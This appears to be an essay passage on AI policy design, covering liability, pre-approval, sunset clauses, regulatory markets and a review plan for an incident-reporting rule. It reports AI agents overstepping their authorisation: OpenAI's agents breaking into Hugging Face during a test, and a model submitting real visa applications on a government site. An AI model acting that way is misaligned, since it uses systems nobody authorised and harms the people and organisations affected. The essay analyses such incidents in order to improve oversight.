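Teachout's point about capture is a good one, and few of the rival proposals address it. Her claim about investors is less convincing, because they financed AI companies for years while the companies' executives warned of catastrophe. She could reply that courts and Congress have weakened liability so much that investors no longer fear it. But even under very strict liability, no company can pay for a catastrophe.

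Suppose a safety measure costs $3 billion and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one percentage point. It is worth $10 billion to the public. But a company worth $200 billion can't lose more than $200 billion, so the measure is worth only $2 billion to its shareholders, who are better off without it. Compulsory insurance would help a little, since an insurer would inspect the company before covering it, but no insurer can pay out $1 trillion either. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when a small accident reveals that a company was risking an uninsurable one. Without something like that, Hugging Face could recover roughly what the break-in cost it, which is tiny compared with the damage a more capable swarm of agents might do.

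Prior approval doesn't depend on what a company can pay, but it works only against harms that somebody has thought to test for, and it delays safe products along with dangerous ones. It can also come too late. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, one of the models involved had not been released, so an agency that examined models only shortly before release would not have examined it in time. California's recommendation to test models throughout their development would solve this problem but add cost and delay.

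The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that regulation works better than liability when firms couldn't pay for the harm they might do, and that liability works better when firms understand the risks better than officials do. Both conditions hold for frontier AI, which is a reason to use both regulation and liability. Approval suits the few dangers that could exceed a developer's wealth and that testers know how to look for. Liability suits smaller and more frequent harms that a court can trace to their cause. California has taken a small step towards combining them. SB 813, a law signed in September, will create government-approved auditors but won't require developers to be audited. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that an audit will be "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a developer's liability if somebody later sues.

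### Making later judgment possible

Legislators can write a law so that people can later tell whether it worked. The simplest way is to record a *baseline*, a measurement of how things stood before the law. This is harder with AI because companies may discover incidents long after they happen. Anthropic disclosed in October that a model had been filling in a practice copy of a government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way between May and August. A count of known incidents made in June would have missed the early ones. If companies then monitor their models more carefully after a law passes, incidents will seem to increase. Evaluators can reduce this problem by making companies search their old logs with the methods they use for new ones.

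Introducing a rule in stages gives evaluators a control group. A city could apply a rule on hiring software to half of its employers this year, chosen at random, and to the rest next year. This works poorly for frontier AI, which has perhaps a dozen leading developers. New York can't serve as a control group for California's law, which started a year earlier than its own, because the same companies offer the same models in both states. Delay can also be dangerous, since a developer not yet covered might cause the disaster the rule was meant to prevent.

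An *expiry date*, or sunset clause, ends a law unless legislators vote to renew it, so the law's supporters have to show that it is worth keeping. But a good law can lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. An American law that protected companies that shared information about cyberattacks expired on September 30, 2025, as the federal government was about to shut down over its budget. Congress revived it temporarily in November without having decided whether it worked. An expiry date is especially risky for a rule against rare disasters, because a few years without one can make the rule look unnecessary. It also gives firms a reason to put off expensive changes in the hope that the law will lapse.

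Scheduled reviews avoid a sudden lapse but may come at the wrong time. The Commission's first full evaluation of the AI Act is due in August 2029, four years after the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. In California, by contrast, the Hugging Face attack prompted recommendations for a new law about four months after it was disclosed. Legislators could get some of that speed by requiring a review after certain kinds of incident, as well as on a fixed date. A timely review may still achieve little if nobody has to respond to it, so Bommasani's idea of agreeing on responses in advance is useful.

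All of these tools require data that companies hold, and a company that controls access can decide which questions outsiders may ask. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but limited them to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. Legal powers can prevent such bargains, but a right to inspect records does little if employees have learned not to keep them. Casper and colleagues quote common legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, since the documents may turn up in court. New York also lets developers redact trade secrets and security details from the reports they publish on their models, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier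 AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley. Those exceptions are reasonable, but somebody outside the company needs to see the unredacted reports.

In 2023, the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious arrangement called *regulatory markets*. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any regulator that missed the government's targets. For hiring software, a target might be a limit on how often the software wrongly rejects qualified applicants.

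Companies might choose the most lenient regulator, much as banks before the 2008 financial crisis could choose the agency that would rate their securities most generously. The government is supposed to prevent this by measuring outcomes, which is feasible for hiring software because it makes thousands of decisions. It is not feasible for catastrophes, because even a careless regulator would probably go years without one. California's new auditors resemble Hadfield and Clark's regulators, and Hadfield was among the experts who advised on the November recommendations. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls them "effectively super-auditors", able to certify more than minimum compliance. But developers don't have to hire them, so an uncooperative developer can avoid them.

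### A review plan for an incident-reporting rule

Suppose a state wants to replace its definition of a critical safety incident with a simpler one. Developers must notify the state within 72 hours of discovering that one of their models has used an outside computer system in a way nobody authorised. They must do so even if it happened in an internal test and nobody was hurt, and they must send a full account within 30 days. The attack on Hugging Face and the visa applications would both count. The stated aim is to stop the same failure from happening again elsewhere, by letting officials warn other developers. Legislators could attach a plan like this one to the bill:

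1. Before the rule takes effect, developers search the previous year's logs for such incidents, and independent security researchers look for them separately.
2. Developers record how many hours their AI agents work and how many hours they spend testing them.
3. Twice a year, state testers stage harmless fake breaches without warning the developers' monitoring staff, and count how many the developers detect and report.
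4. An evaluator who did not help write the rule, and who can read every report in full, publishes results after one year and again after two.
5. Legislators decide before the vote what they will do in response to each possible result.

An evaluator could learn very little from the number of reports alone. Suppose 200 incidents occurred in the year before the rule, and developers detected 30% of them and voluntarily reported half of those, which makes 30 reports. In the rule's second year, 150 incidents occurred, and developers detected 80% of them and reported 90% of those, which makes 108 reports. Reports would have more than tripled even though incidents had fallen by a quarter.

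The evaluator can't observe the 200 or the 150, but can estimate them from the researchers' separate search. Suppose the researchers find 40 incidents in each of the two years. In the first year, developers had reported 6 of those 40, or 15%, so the evaluator would divide the 30 reports by 0.15 and estimate a total of 200. In the later year, developers had reported 29 of the 40, or 72.5%, so dividing the 108 reports by 0.725 gives a total of about 149. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The estimate will be too low if researchers and developers both tend to notice the biggest incidents. The fake breaches help to check for this because the testers know how many they staged. The evaluator should also allow for growth. If agents worked three times as many hours in the second period, incidents per hour fell by 75%, although total incidents fell by only 25%.

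A fall in incidents could still have other causes, such as better models. Every leading developer is subject to the rule, so the evaluator has no control group of companies, but can compare two types of incident within the same companies. Warnings should mostly prevent repeats, meaning failures caused by a weakness that some developer had discovered at least three months earlier, and do less to prevent new kinds of failure. If repeats fell from 100 to 45 while new kinds of failure rose from 100 to 105, a difference-in-differences calculation would estimate that the rule prevented 60 repeats (the fall of 55 plus the rise of 5 expected without the rule). This estimate would be too high if developers had also begun to warn each other voluntarily, so the evaluator should ask them when they heard of each weakness and from whom.

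Legislators should define failure before they see any of these figures. They might decide that the rule has failed if, after two years, developers report fewer than half of the staged breaches, or if repeat failures have not fallen by at least a quarter relative to new kinds of failure. If developers aren't reporting, the state should enforce the rule better or rewrite its definition. If they are reporting but the same failures keep happening, more reports won't help. The state should then find out whether officials pass on the warnings and whether developers act on them, and repeal the rule if it can't fix the problem.

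Arnold and Llerena warn that a company may do fewer or less rigorous risk assessments if each one could create a duty to report. Reports would then fall because developers were looking less hard for risks, which is why the plan includes recording hours of testing. If those hours drop sharply after the rule takes effect, the state should set a minimum.

Even a good result would not show that the rule made a catastrophe less likely, because a catastrophe might have different causes from the incidents the rule catches. Each full report should therefore state whether a more capable model could have used the same weakness to do much more damage, and the evaluator should count those cases separately.
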